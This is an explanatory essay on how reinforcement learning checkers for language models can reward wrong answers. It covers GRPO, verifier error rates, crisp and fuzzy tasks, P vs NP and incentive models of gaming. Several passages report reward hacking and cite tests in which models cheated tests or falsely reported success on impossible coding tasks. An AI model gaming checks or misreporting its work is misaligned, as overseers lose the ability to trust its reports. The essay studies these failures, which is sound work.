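# When seeming correct costs less than being correct: checking, faking and what training rewards

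## The three costs: being right, checking, and passing off a wrong answer

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and reward. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, apply it after the model has learned to predict text. They sample several answers to a question, score each one, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The checker is whatever does the scoring. It can be a few lines of code that compare an answer with a key, a suite of software tests, a human rater, or another language model. The policy is the model's behaviour at a given point in training, meaning which answers it gives and how often.

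Developers want right answers, but training adjusts the model based only on the scores. It reinforces a wrong answer that the checker accepts as much as a right one. So it matters how hard it is, on a given task, to produce a right answer and to produce a wrong one that passes. A computer that checks a proof line by line will hardly ever accept a wrong one. Plausible but bad personal advice is easy to write and may well please the person who asked for it.

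### Training on a checker's verdict

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced. For each question the policy produces a group of $G$ answers, and the checker gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. The method then computes how far each reward lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

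Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Training makes the answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model gives eight answers to one maths question, three right and five wrong, and a checker accepts two of the right answers and one of the wrong ones. Accepted answers get a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, calculates the standard deviation by averaging the squared distances from the mean over the whole group and taking the square root, which here gives about 0.484. An accepted answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, and a rejected one (0 − 0.375)/0.484.

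| Answers | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted (true positive) | 2 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Right, rejected (false negative) | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Wrong, accepted (false positive) | 1 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Wrong, rejected (true negative) | 4 | 0 | −0.77 |

This checker accepts two in three right answers (its true positive rate) and one in five wrong answers (its false positive rate). The formula treats the accepted wrong answer the same as the two accepted right ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts" (a verifier is a checker).

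Because of the division by the standard deviation, if only one of the eight answers passes, its advantage is +2.65, about twice as large as before. On a very hard question, that answer may well be wrong, and training then reinforces it unusually strongly. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows the method at scale. At each training step, the developers sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program applied simple rules to check them, comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known result or running submitted code against test cases. One version of the model, which had only this kind of training, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. No such rule existed for general requests, so the developers trained another model to predict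 which answer a reader would prefer. They used its scores for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, where a model earns reward by satisfying the checker without doing the intended task. They named writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build.

### The costs, on a Sudoku and on a career

The maths rules and the preference model were both quick, but they differed in how easily a bad answer could score well. To describe that difference, it helps to separate three costs. The first is the cost of producing a right answer. The second is the cost of checking an answer, whoever wrote it. The third, the faking cost, is the cost of producing a wrong answer that the checker accepts.

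Costs can mean effort or the number of attempts. In the group of eight, three answers were right, so a right answer took about 2.7 attempts on average, while an accepted wrong one took eight. The cost ratio is the cost of faking divided by the cost of being right, which is 3 here. It would be 2 if we counted only the right answers that this checker accepted. When the ratio is below one, faking is the easier way to earn the reward.

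A Sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid, partly filled in, which the solver completes so that every row, column and three-by-three box holds each digit from 1 to 9 once. Finding the solution can take a lot of effort. Sakana AI (2025), a company that built a test for AI models out of these puzzles, describes the hardest ones as extremely difficult even for professional solvers. Checking an answer takes little effort, because the checker only has to confirm that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes holds every digit once and that nobody has altered the printed digits. No amount of effort can make a wrong answer pass, because any grid that meets these conditions is a solution.

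Suppose a 41-year-old hospital pharmacist asks a chatbot whether to retrain as a teacher. Good advice probably depends on things the question leaves out, such as savings, health and what is wrong with the present job. If the answer is checked only by asking the pharmacist to rate it just after reading, the check takes two minutes. But a warm, well-organised page that ignores all of this missing information might get the same rating as good advice, and any current model can write such a page on the first attempt.

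A quick check does not by itself make Sudoku a safe task. Suppose a checker only confirms that every cell holds a digit from 1 to 9. It runs faster than the full check, and the puzzle is as hard to solve as before, but anyone can now pass by typing 5 in every empty cell. Conversely, a slower check can make bad advice harder to pass off. Interviewing the pharmacist five years later is slow and expensive, but pleasant prose alone would no longer be enough to pass. The difficulty of being right can also change on its own. A child's Sudoku is easy to solve and still impossible to fake under the full rules.

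Xu, He and colleagues (2026) used a real counterpart of the lazy checker in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it checked only whether an answer had the required format and used permitted values, not whether it solved the puzzle. Every answer it rejected was wrong, but it also accepted 65% of the wrong answers from one small model and 44% of those from a somewhat larger one. These percentages are its false positive rates. Of the answers it accepted, 73% of the small model's and 78% of the larger model's were wrong. The larger model's share was higher, despite its lower false positive rate, because it solved fewer of the puzzles to begin with. A developer therefore can't work out from a checker's error rate alone how much of the reward goes to wrong answers.

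Error rates can also differ between checkers on the same kind of task. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, but rejected 10.4% of right ones. A language model judging the same kind of answer accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

A false positive rate is an average over the wrong answers that a policy happens to give. The faking cost depends on the easiest wrong answer that gets through, which the policy may hardly ever give at first, so the rate can be low even when faking is easy. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) sets three separate requirements for a checker: its verdicts must track the truth, running it must take far less work than producing an answer, and a system trained against it must not be able to systematically earn reward for false claims. The paper's small experiment shows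 how a checker can fail the third requirement. The task was to find a short program, built from six possible instructions, that turned given inputs into given outputs. One checker ran each program. The other was a simple statistical model that used only the program's length and which instructions and pairs of instructions it contained.

Reddy M and Karmakar then sampled increasing numbers of candidates and kept whichever one the checker scored highest. With a single candidate, programs got 8% of the test cases right on average. With 2,048 candidates, the checker that ran the programs picked ones that got 83% right. The statistical checker's picks improved until about 512 candidates and then fell back to 10%, while the scores it gave them kept rising. In a much larger space of programs, the true quality levelled off instead of collapsing, so the size of the failure varies with the task. In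 both settings, the statistical checker was quick and looked useful as long as nobody searched very hard for high scores.

Claims about "verifiable" tasks therefore need some care. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists speed and low noise as separate conditions for easy verification, where low noise means that the verdict closely follows the answer's real quality. People who repeat the law often remember speed, but low noise is closer to what matters for faking. Even so, the statistical checker shows that a verdict can follow quality fairly well across ordinary answers and still be badly wrong about the highest-scoring ones.

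A checker can also be used to produce answers, by proposing candidates and testing each one until something passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training for open-ended tasks, points out that the gap between producing and checking is then the work of searching. Whether a clever method can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question. A Sudoku with fifty empty cells can be filled in about 5 × 10^47 ways, so blind search is hopeless under the full rules. Under the lazy programmer's rules, it ends at the first attempt, because the search stops at whatever the checker accepts, right or wrong.

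### What counts as a right answer

All of this assumes that an answer can be wrong even if the checker accepts it. This is true of a Sudoku, because the rules alone determine which grids are solutions.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tasks in which the question lacks needed context from tasks in which evaluators disagree for subjective reasons. The pharmacist's request for career advice has both problems. If only context is missing, there is still a definite right answer, which someone who knew the savings and the health problems could recognise. But if two sensible advisers with the same facts would still disagree, because one puts security first and the other meaning, no single set of answers is right for every evaluator. A usable standard is to count advice as wrong if it rests on a false claim, or if the person asking would reject it after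 learning the relevant facts and taking time to think. Much advice would still be merely better or worse, but this standard rules out a page that pleases the pharmacist for two minutes and recommends a course they cannot afford.

The criterion written for the checker may also differ from what the user wanted. A beginner who asks for help with a Sudoku may want a hint about the next step, in which case a finished grid spoils the puzzle even though it is correct by the rules. The checker is right to accept the grid under its criterion, and a stricter checker would accept it too.

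The same thing happens with rubrics, written lists of weighted criteria for grading open-ended answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used rubrics to train models on medical questions. When a weak judge applied the rubric, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, that share did not grow. Yet other judges, working without the rubric, still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the questions, because the rubric itself rewarded the wrong thing.

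### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks, and the open question

Alignment researchers call tasks like the puzzle "crisp" and tasks like the advice "fuzzy". Jan Leike wrote about the two kinds of task in November 2024 in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives definitions that follow his. A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on which answers are correct. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a task can be fuzzy because the goal is unclear, or because success is hard to check even when everyone knows the goal. It also argues that benchmarks seldom include fuzzy tasks because they are hard to grade. If so, published scores mostly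 measure performance on crisp tasks.

Answers to a fuzzy task can still be hard to fake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of saying whether a picture contains a bus. Nobody can write down exact criteria for a bus, but a person looking at the picture will rarely accept a wrong answer. They worry instead about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On those tasks, they argue, training on human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. How easy an answer is to fake depends on the checker as well as the task, so even a crisp task can be very easy to fake if the checker is bad, as the logic puzzles showed.

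Complaints about finished models fit this picture. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have completed work when they have not, mostly on larger, harder tasks. In the extreme case, a task has no right answer, so faking one always takes less effort than being right. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks from spring 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of cases and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%.

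Those rates are high, but we would expect 100% if models simply took the easier route to a reward. The figures do not settle the matter, because they come from finished models whose training covered many other things. The cost ratio could also mislead, because training can only reinforce answers that the policy already gives sometimes. A wrong answer that would pass the checker earns nothing if it is never sampled, however easy it is to produce. The question is whether the cost ratio still predicts if training will lead to a policy that gives right answers or one that gives wrong answers the checker accepts.

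## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

Many hopes for training AI on checkable tasks start from the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. The theory of computation has a precise version of this idea, which compares how hard it is to produce a right answer with how hard it is to check one. It leaves out how hard it is to produce a wrong answer that passes the check, because its checkers never make mistakes.

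### One formula, searched and checked

Consider this formula, in which $x$, $y$ and $z$ can each be true or false:

$$(x \lor y \lor z) \land (x \lor y \lor \lnot z) \land (x \lor \lnot y \lor z) \land (x \lor \lnot y \lor \lnot z) \land (\lnot x \lor y \lor z)$$

The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Each bracketed group is a clause, and the formula is true only if every clause contains at least one true entry. 3-SAT, short for satisfiability with three entries per clause, is the problem of deciding whether any choice of values makes such a formula true.

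Someone who sees no shortcut can try the eight possible assignments in order. Setting every variable to false violates the first clause. Making only $z$ true violates the second, only $y$ the third, both $y$ and $z$ the fourth, and only $x$ the fifth. The sixth attempt, with $x$ and $z$ true and $y$ false, works. Checking it takes one pass through the formula. $x$ makes the first four clauses true, and $z$ makes the fifth true.

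With 100 variables, checking still takes one pass, but there are about 1.3 × 10^30 assignments to search. Shortcuts can shrink the search. In the small formula, the first four clauses combine $x$ with every possible pair of entries for $y$ and $z$, so $x$ must be true and only half the assignments remain. Nobody knows whether any method can find enough shortcuts to solve every formula quickly.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. For 3-SAT, that proof is a working assignment. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems that a computer can answer quickly without being given a proof. Every problem in P is also in NP. If P ≠ NP, some NP problems are outside P, and 3-SAT is one of them, because a fast method for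 3-SAT would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, but the question is still open.

### What P ≠ NP would and would not establish

A proof of P ≠ NP would show that no method solves every 3-SAT formula quickly as the formulas grow. It would not show that typical formulas are hard, because a method that is slow only on a rare family of formulas still fails to solve every formula quickly. It also would not apply to a nine-by-nine Sudoku, because "quickly" describes how the work grows with the size of the input, and the size of that puzzle is fixed.

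A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that checking is generally easy either, because NP is defined to include only problems whose answers are easy to check. It would have no bearing on career advice, which has no formal definition of a right answer. Even within NP, only "yes" answers have to be easy to check. One working assignment proves that a formula has a solution, but there may be no short proof that a formula has none.

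P ≠ NP would also leave the size of the gap open. Researchers used to take a size for 3-SAT from a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest formulas with $n$ variables. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the new algorithm needs at most

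$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, where the $O$ hides constant factors. As $n$ grows, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of $n$.

Fortnow notes that the algorithm brings nothing new for some other NP problems, such as planning the shortest round trip through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It also doesn't make hard 3-SAT formulas any easier to solve in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any formula that fits in a computer's memory. But because of the refutation, nobody can now cite the hypothesis for how much harder solving must be than checking.

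### The halting program and the pile of sand

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued that people carry the intuition from NP that checking is easier than producing over to tasks where nothing supports it. NP consists of problems whose answers are easy to check, so he finds it unsurprising that the intuition fits them. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever. A single line that prints a word is enough, but no method can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it halts.

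Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that most people's intuition about checking comes from everyday delegation. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He compared the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the person who asked for it can request a taller one instead. Likewise, someone who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for another one.

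This reply works against the halting example, which compares writing one program of your choice with judging every program anyone could write. A requester can choose to accept only clear cases. For instance, a checker that rejects every program with a loop or a recursive call will never pass one that runs forever. Training a model to pass this checker would produce programs that halt, but hardly any of them would be useful.

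Checkers can reject too many valid solutions. In *VerifierBench* (2026), AI agents wrote checkers using the information available for solving each task. Across all 36 configurations, these checkers accepted valid solutions less reliably than they rejected invalid ones. Most of the false rejections in the analysed records came from checkers that rejected every case of their task.

Wentworth replied that bad answers that look clearly good are a bigger problem than borderline cases, because nobody knows to ask for another try. A checker has to work for any input, and an adversary will look for inputs that fool both the checker and the person relying on it. Wentworth also argued that Christiano's examples support the opposite conclusion. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and writing a secure program is easier than confirming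 that an existing one has no holes.

Christiano granted that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. But he said that delegation only needs a meaningful chance of catching bad work, and that a security flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. He had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking but malicious programs, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown them. AI systems could therefore help find flaws in each other's work, which is also the idea behind training them to debate. Wentworth replied that a lack of known counterexamples is weak evidence, because people mostly don't notice the flaws that fool them. Christiano responded that one can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise, and that in software a successful attack settles the argument.

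A flaw in a program is like an assignment that satisfies a formula, because whoever finds it can prove it to others. The claim that a program has no flaws is more like the claim that a formula has no solution, which may have no short proof. Confirming reported flaws one by one does not establish that none are left.

Wentworth points out that ordinary products can also have problems that are hard to check for. You can tell at once that a chair holds your weight, but if the chair, desk and screen force your neck into a bad angle, the pain comes hours later and its cause is not obvious. Similarly, someone choosing a refrigerator can see that it is cold and fits the kitchen, but not whether the compressor will fail in four years. Getting someone else to make a thing with the properties you can check is usually easy, but those properties seldom include everything you care about.

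Christiano's argument holds when the requester can recognise some clearly good answers and no bad answer looks like them, as with a Sudoku under the full rules. Wentworth's argument holds when bad answers can look clearly good. The problem he describes can arise in training without a malicious author, because training reinforces any answer that passes. The checker only has to judge the answers that the policy comes to produce, but training pushes the policy towards bad answers that the checker accepts.

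A meaningful chance of being caught also discourages cheating less in training than in ordinary life. An employee who commits fraud may lose their job the first time someone notices, while a policy that gives a rejected answer only misses one reward. If the checker catches half of all faked answers and honest attempts succeed a tenth of the time, faking still earns five times as much reward on average.

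### The verifier's law

Wei's verifier's law, from July 2025, applies the intuition about checking directly to training. Besides tying ease of training to ease of verification, he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. How verifiable a task is depends on five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what good solutions are.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
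3. It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. The verdict follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. It is easy to rank several solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Wei notes that checking an answer can be as hard as producing it, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. He adds that preparation, such as supplying an answer key to a maths problem or writing thorough tests for a program, can make checking easier.

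His explanation is that when verdicts are quick and informative, a model can take many training steps and learn a lot from each. As evidence, he observes that most AI benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he also notes that a benchmark that doesn't meet the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, existing benchmarks include few tasks that are hard to check, and we can't learn much from them about how training goes on such tasks.

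None of the five conditions requires that a wrong answer be hard to pass off as correct. Wei gives the example that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly, but a layperson who clicks through the site would not notice that it stores passwords without protection. The fourth condition comes closest to ruling this out, but a good match on ordinary answers is not enough, as the statistical checker of short programs showed.

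Reddy M and Karmakar worked out when a close correlation would be enough. If a checker's scores and the true quality of answers follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, and a developer keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates, the expected gain in true quality is $\rho$ times what a perfect checker would deliver. A noisy checker slows progress but never reverses it, because its errors are random and searching harder for high scores does not favour them.

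Some actual checkers did worse than this formula predicts, and others did better. In a large space of programs, a checker with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 0.32 of the perfect checker's gain at 4,096 candidates, because its errors were not only random noise. Language models that judged code had a correlation of only about 0.12 but achieved 0.74 of the perfect checker's gain at 32 candidates, because they ranked the top answers well. Correlation across ordinary answers therefore poorly predicted how a checker did on the answers it scored highest.

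### Measuring the gap in language models

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how hard it is to produce a right answer and how hard it is to recognise one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre distinguish three kinds in *The Future of Facts* (2026). A factual gap is between recalling a fact and recognising it. A computational gap arises when solving a problem takes more work than checking a solution, as with satisfiability. An aesthetic gap is between writing a good story and recognising one.

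An influential way of measuring the gap comes from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*. They had a model answer each question 128 times and then grade its own answers. For answers that are either right or wrong, the gap is the improvement from keeping only those with good grades:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the kept answers} - \text{accuracy of all answers}$$

In the earlier example, three of the eight answers were right, and the checker accepted three answers, two of which were right. The gap is 2/3 − 3/8, or about 29 percentage points. For a single question, the gap is positive whenever the checker accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. It therefore measures whether the checker's verdicts are informative, not how much effort it takes to produce or check an answer.

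Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on 3,610 trivia questions and 288 four-by-four Sudokus. Model size is given in billions of adjustable parameters, and all results are in percent or percentage points.

| Model size | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 29.09 | 0.79 | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| 72 | 41.45 | 0.28 | 8.82 | 16.99 |

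On trivia, models hardly improved by grading their own answers, presumably because a model that does not know a fact still does not know it when it checks. On Sudoku, filtering almost tripled the largest model's accuracy but did not help the others. Easy checking only benefits a model that can carry out the check. These are old models, and current ones may well do better on such small puzzles.

Davidson and colleagues found that newer models were clearly better at checking facts than at producing them, which seems to contradict the trivia result. GPT-5.4 gave the right final score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013. When the researchers proposed a score instead, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Part of the difference comes from the format, because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces an exact score.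 More importantly, the researchers supplied the candidates. A model may recognise a right answer that it would not have produced, but this does not help it choose among its own answers if none of them is right. Song and colleagues' setting is closer to training, where the answers come from the model being trained.

Davidson and colleagues also trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, to see where the factual gap comes from. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them, and they retained the ability to recognise them better when later trained on other material. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A model used as a checker could therefore accept an outdated answer that it would no longer give itself.

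*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) examines computational gaps more broadly, comparing 37 models on nine benchmarks. Checking helped most on satisfiability, Sudoku and school mathematics, and less on questions that depend on knowledge. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker of a different family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking. The stronger reasoning models gained almost nothing from a separate round of self-checking, probably in part because they already check themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for two older families.

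Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are harder to grade than final answers. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the individual steps of their own solutions to difficult problems. They consistently graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. But this only shows that the models did better than a grader that approved every step, because such a grader's score would equal the share of steps that were right.

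*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. A judge that accepts every proof scores 50%. Six models judged olympiad proofs that human experts had graded, and scored between 76.6% and 87.7%. The small models were only about ten points behind the best, although the gap between small and large models in solving such problems is much wider. Their main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, and sometimes supplied a missing argument themselves instead of marking the gap as an error. A stricter prompt almost eliminated these mistakes in most models, but it also made them reject many more correct proofs.

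The evidence for an aesthetic gap is less direct. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, small models wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair and picked a winner. GPT-5.2 preferred the winners to the models' ordinary stories more than half the time, and more often as the number of stories grew. This only shows that a small model's judgments agree with a larger model's. However, *Rubric Curriculum RL* then trained a model on such comparisons, starting with one criterion and adding others over time. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

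The gap also changes as models train on their own verdicts. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer maths questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and trained them using the last answer as a reference. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and the average gap shrank by 26–40%. In Song and colleagues' experiments, where each model trained on the answers it had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models may simply have learned to produce answers they could already recognise as right. But their answers also became less varied, and Song and colleagues suspect that on some questions the models had settled on wrong answers that they could not tell from right ones.

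Selection can have a similar effect without any training. Song and colleagues also ran knockout tournaments, in which a model compared its own answers in pairs and the winners went on to the next round. Each round generally improved accuracy by less than the one before. Their explanation is that the wrong answers left in later rounds are increasingly the ones the model misjudges.

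## What it costs to make a wrong answer pass

The checkers in the definition of NP never accept a wrong answer, so computer scientists need other tools to describe checkers that someone can fool. Cryptographers ask how much computation it takes to fool one. Economists ask when someone who wants a good score will earn it and when they will fake it.

### False proofs that nobody can find

In a proof system, a prover produces a proof of some statement and a verifier accepts or rejects it. The system is perfectly sound if the verifier never accepts a proof of a false statement. No amount of effort can then make a wrong answer pass, as with a Sudoku checked against all the rules.

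In *Computationally Sound Proofs*, Micali (2000) deliberately accepted a weaker guarantee, which he calls computational soundness. False statements can have proofs that the verifier accepts, but finding one takes more computation than anyone could carry out. The statements are about computations, for example that a certain program turns a certain input into a certain output in a million steps. In return for the weaker guarantee, checking a proof takes far less work than repeating a long computation, whatever the computation is.

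In simplified form, the construction has four steps:

1. The prover rewrites the record of the computation in a longer, redundant form. If the statement is false, any such record has so many inconsistencies that reading a few random places reveals one at least half the time.
2. The prover condenses the record into one short value using a hash function, which scrambles data into a short, random-looking string. It hashes the pieces in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. Changing any piece later would change the final value.
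3. A random function, applied to that value, picks the places that the verifier will read.
4. The prover reveals those places, with the hashes that tie them to the short value.

A prover who knew the places before fixing the record could write something suitable in each of them and would always succeed. Under this procedure, a faker can only alter the false record slightly, compute the new value and see whether the new places happen to miss every inconsistency. If the verifier reads $k$ independent samples, each of which misses with probability at most one half, then

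$$\Pr[\text{a false record passes}] \le 2^{-k}$$

The faker therefore needs at least about $2^k$ attempts on average, which is roughly a million for $k = 20$ and 1.3 × 10^30 for $k = 100$. Each extra sample adds a little to the verifier's work and doubles the work of faking. An honest proof takes only moderately more work, so the designer can make the ratio of faking work to honest work as large as they like.

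Micali points out that a proof's existence is no longer enough to convince us, since false statements have proofs too. We also have to believe that whoever produced the proof had limited computing power, and we have to trust the random function. Real systems replace that function with a hash function and assume that nobody can exploit the difference. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) describes a way to exploit it and make a commercially available proof system certify false statements.

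Hardly any checker of AI answers has a bound like this. Finding one bad essay that a rater accepts shows that faking takes at most the effort spent finding it. Failing to find one doesn't show that faking is hard, because someone else may know an easier way to fool the rater.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose a consultant has ten units of effort to put into a report. Each unit can go into honest work, such as checking the figures, or into polish that makes the report look thorough. A careful reader gives 3 points per unit of honest work and 2 per unit of polish. A consultant who only wants a high score will put all ten units into honest work, because that earns 30 points and polish would earn 20. One point takes a third of a unit of honest work or half a unit of polish, so the cost ratio is 1.5.

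A hurried reader notices only half of the honest work, so each unit of it earns 1.5 points. Honest work now earns 15 points in total and polish still earns 20, so the consultant switches to polish. If a unit of honest work earns $h$ points and a unit of polish earns $p$, the cost ratio is $h/p$, and the consultant switches when it falls below one.

The hurried reader can also use audits to move the switch back without reading any more carefully. Suppose an audit catches polished reports with probability $q$, and any report it catches scores zero. Ten units of polish then earn $20(1-q)$ points on average, which is less than 15 once $q$ exceeds a quarter.

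| Checker | Ten units of honest work | Ten units of polish | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Hurried reader | 15 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Hurried reader, audit catches 10% | 15 | 18 | 0.83 |
| Hurried reader, audit catches 40% | 15 | 12 | 1.25 |

The consultant switches completely only because every unit of polish earns the same number of points. If successive units earned 5, 4, 2.5, 2 and 1 points, and further units earned nothing, the consultant would put two units into polish for the careful reader and four for the hurried one (without audits).

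Many real checkers have a pass mark. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can either improve, which costs more but is reliable, or manipulate their results, which costs less but may fail. The relative cost and effectiveness of the two options determine the overall pattern of behaviour, and moving the pass mark only changes which people switch. In every pattern, those close to the mark choose manipulation.

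### Work that the checker cannot see

The hurried reader at least noticed some of the honest work. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs in which nobody can measure an important part of the work. For example, a client who hires a builder to renovate a house can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder is happy to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how that effort is divided among tasks, and that the job is worthless to the client if the unmeasured part gets no attention.

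Say the builder is happy to do ten units of work. For a fixed fee, the client can ask for six units of care and four of speed, and will get them. If the client adds even a small bonus for speed, the builder earns more by moving each unit from care to speed, and so puts no work into care. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to paying teachers by test scores, which may draw teachers' effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. But if teaching basic skills also makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, the case for rewarding test scores gets stronger. The harm done by a partial measure therefore depends on whether the measured and unmeasured work compete for effort.

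A developer training an AI model can't copy the fixed fee, because training has no effect if every answer gets the same score. The nearest equivalent is to limit training on a doubtful measure, as DeepSeek-AI did when it used its preference model for only the last 400 steps.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a scoring rule can get someone to improve instead of gaming the rule. In their main example, a teacher grades a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, while a student can also cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose a unit of studying adds 2 points to each mark, and a unit of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one mark only. Studying is then the slower way to raise either mark, but the teacher can still make it the best choice by balancing the weights. This table shows the final grade of a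 student who puts ten units into a single activity:

| Weight of test / homework | Studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 80% / 20% | 20 | 24 | 6 |
| 50% / 50% | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 20% / 80% | 20 | 6 | 24 |

Studying is best as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. More generally, let $s_T$ and $s_W$ be the points per unit that studying adds to the test and the homework, and let $c_T$ and $c_W$ be the points from cheating and copying. Some weighting makes studying the best choice exactly when

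$$\frac{s_T}{c_T} + \frac{s_W}{c_W} \ge 1$$

The left side is the amount of cheating and copying that would replace one unit of studying without changing either mark. In the example it is 2/3 + 2/3, or 4/3 units, so the swap would take more effort than studying. If cheating and copying earned 5 points, the swap would take only 0.8 units, and the student could use the remaining 0.2 to raise the marks further, whatever the weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a weighted sum can get the student to study if any rule can, as long as better marks never lower the grade under that rule.

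The left side is also a ratio, the cost of faking everything a unit of honest work would show divided by the cost of that unit. Several criteria can therefore be hard to game together even if each is easy to game alone. This works only if honest work raises the scores on all of them and each trick raises only one. Adding criteria to a rubric would not help if confident, fluent prose raised the scores on all of them.

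The size of the student's effort budget doesn't affect whether a suitable rule exists, though it can affect which weights are right. In this model, having more time doesn't make a student harder to motivate, but becoming better at cheating may.

### Services that the buyer cannot judge afterwards

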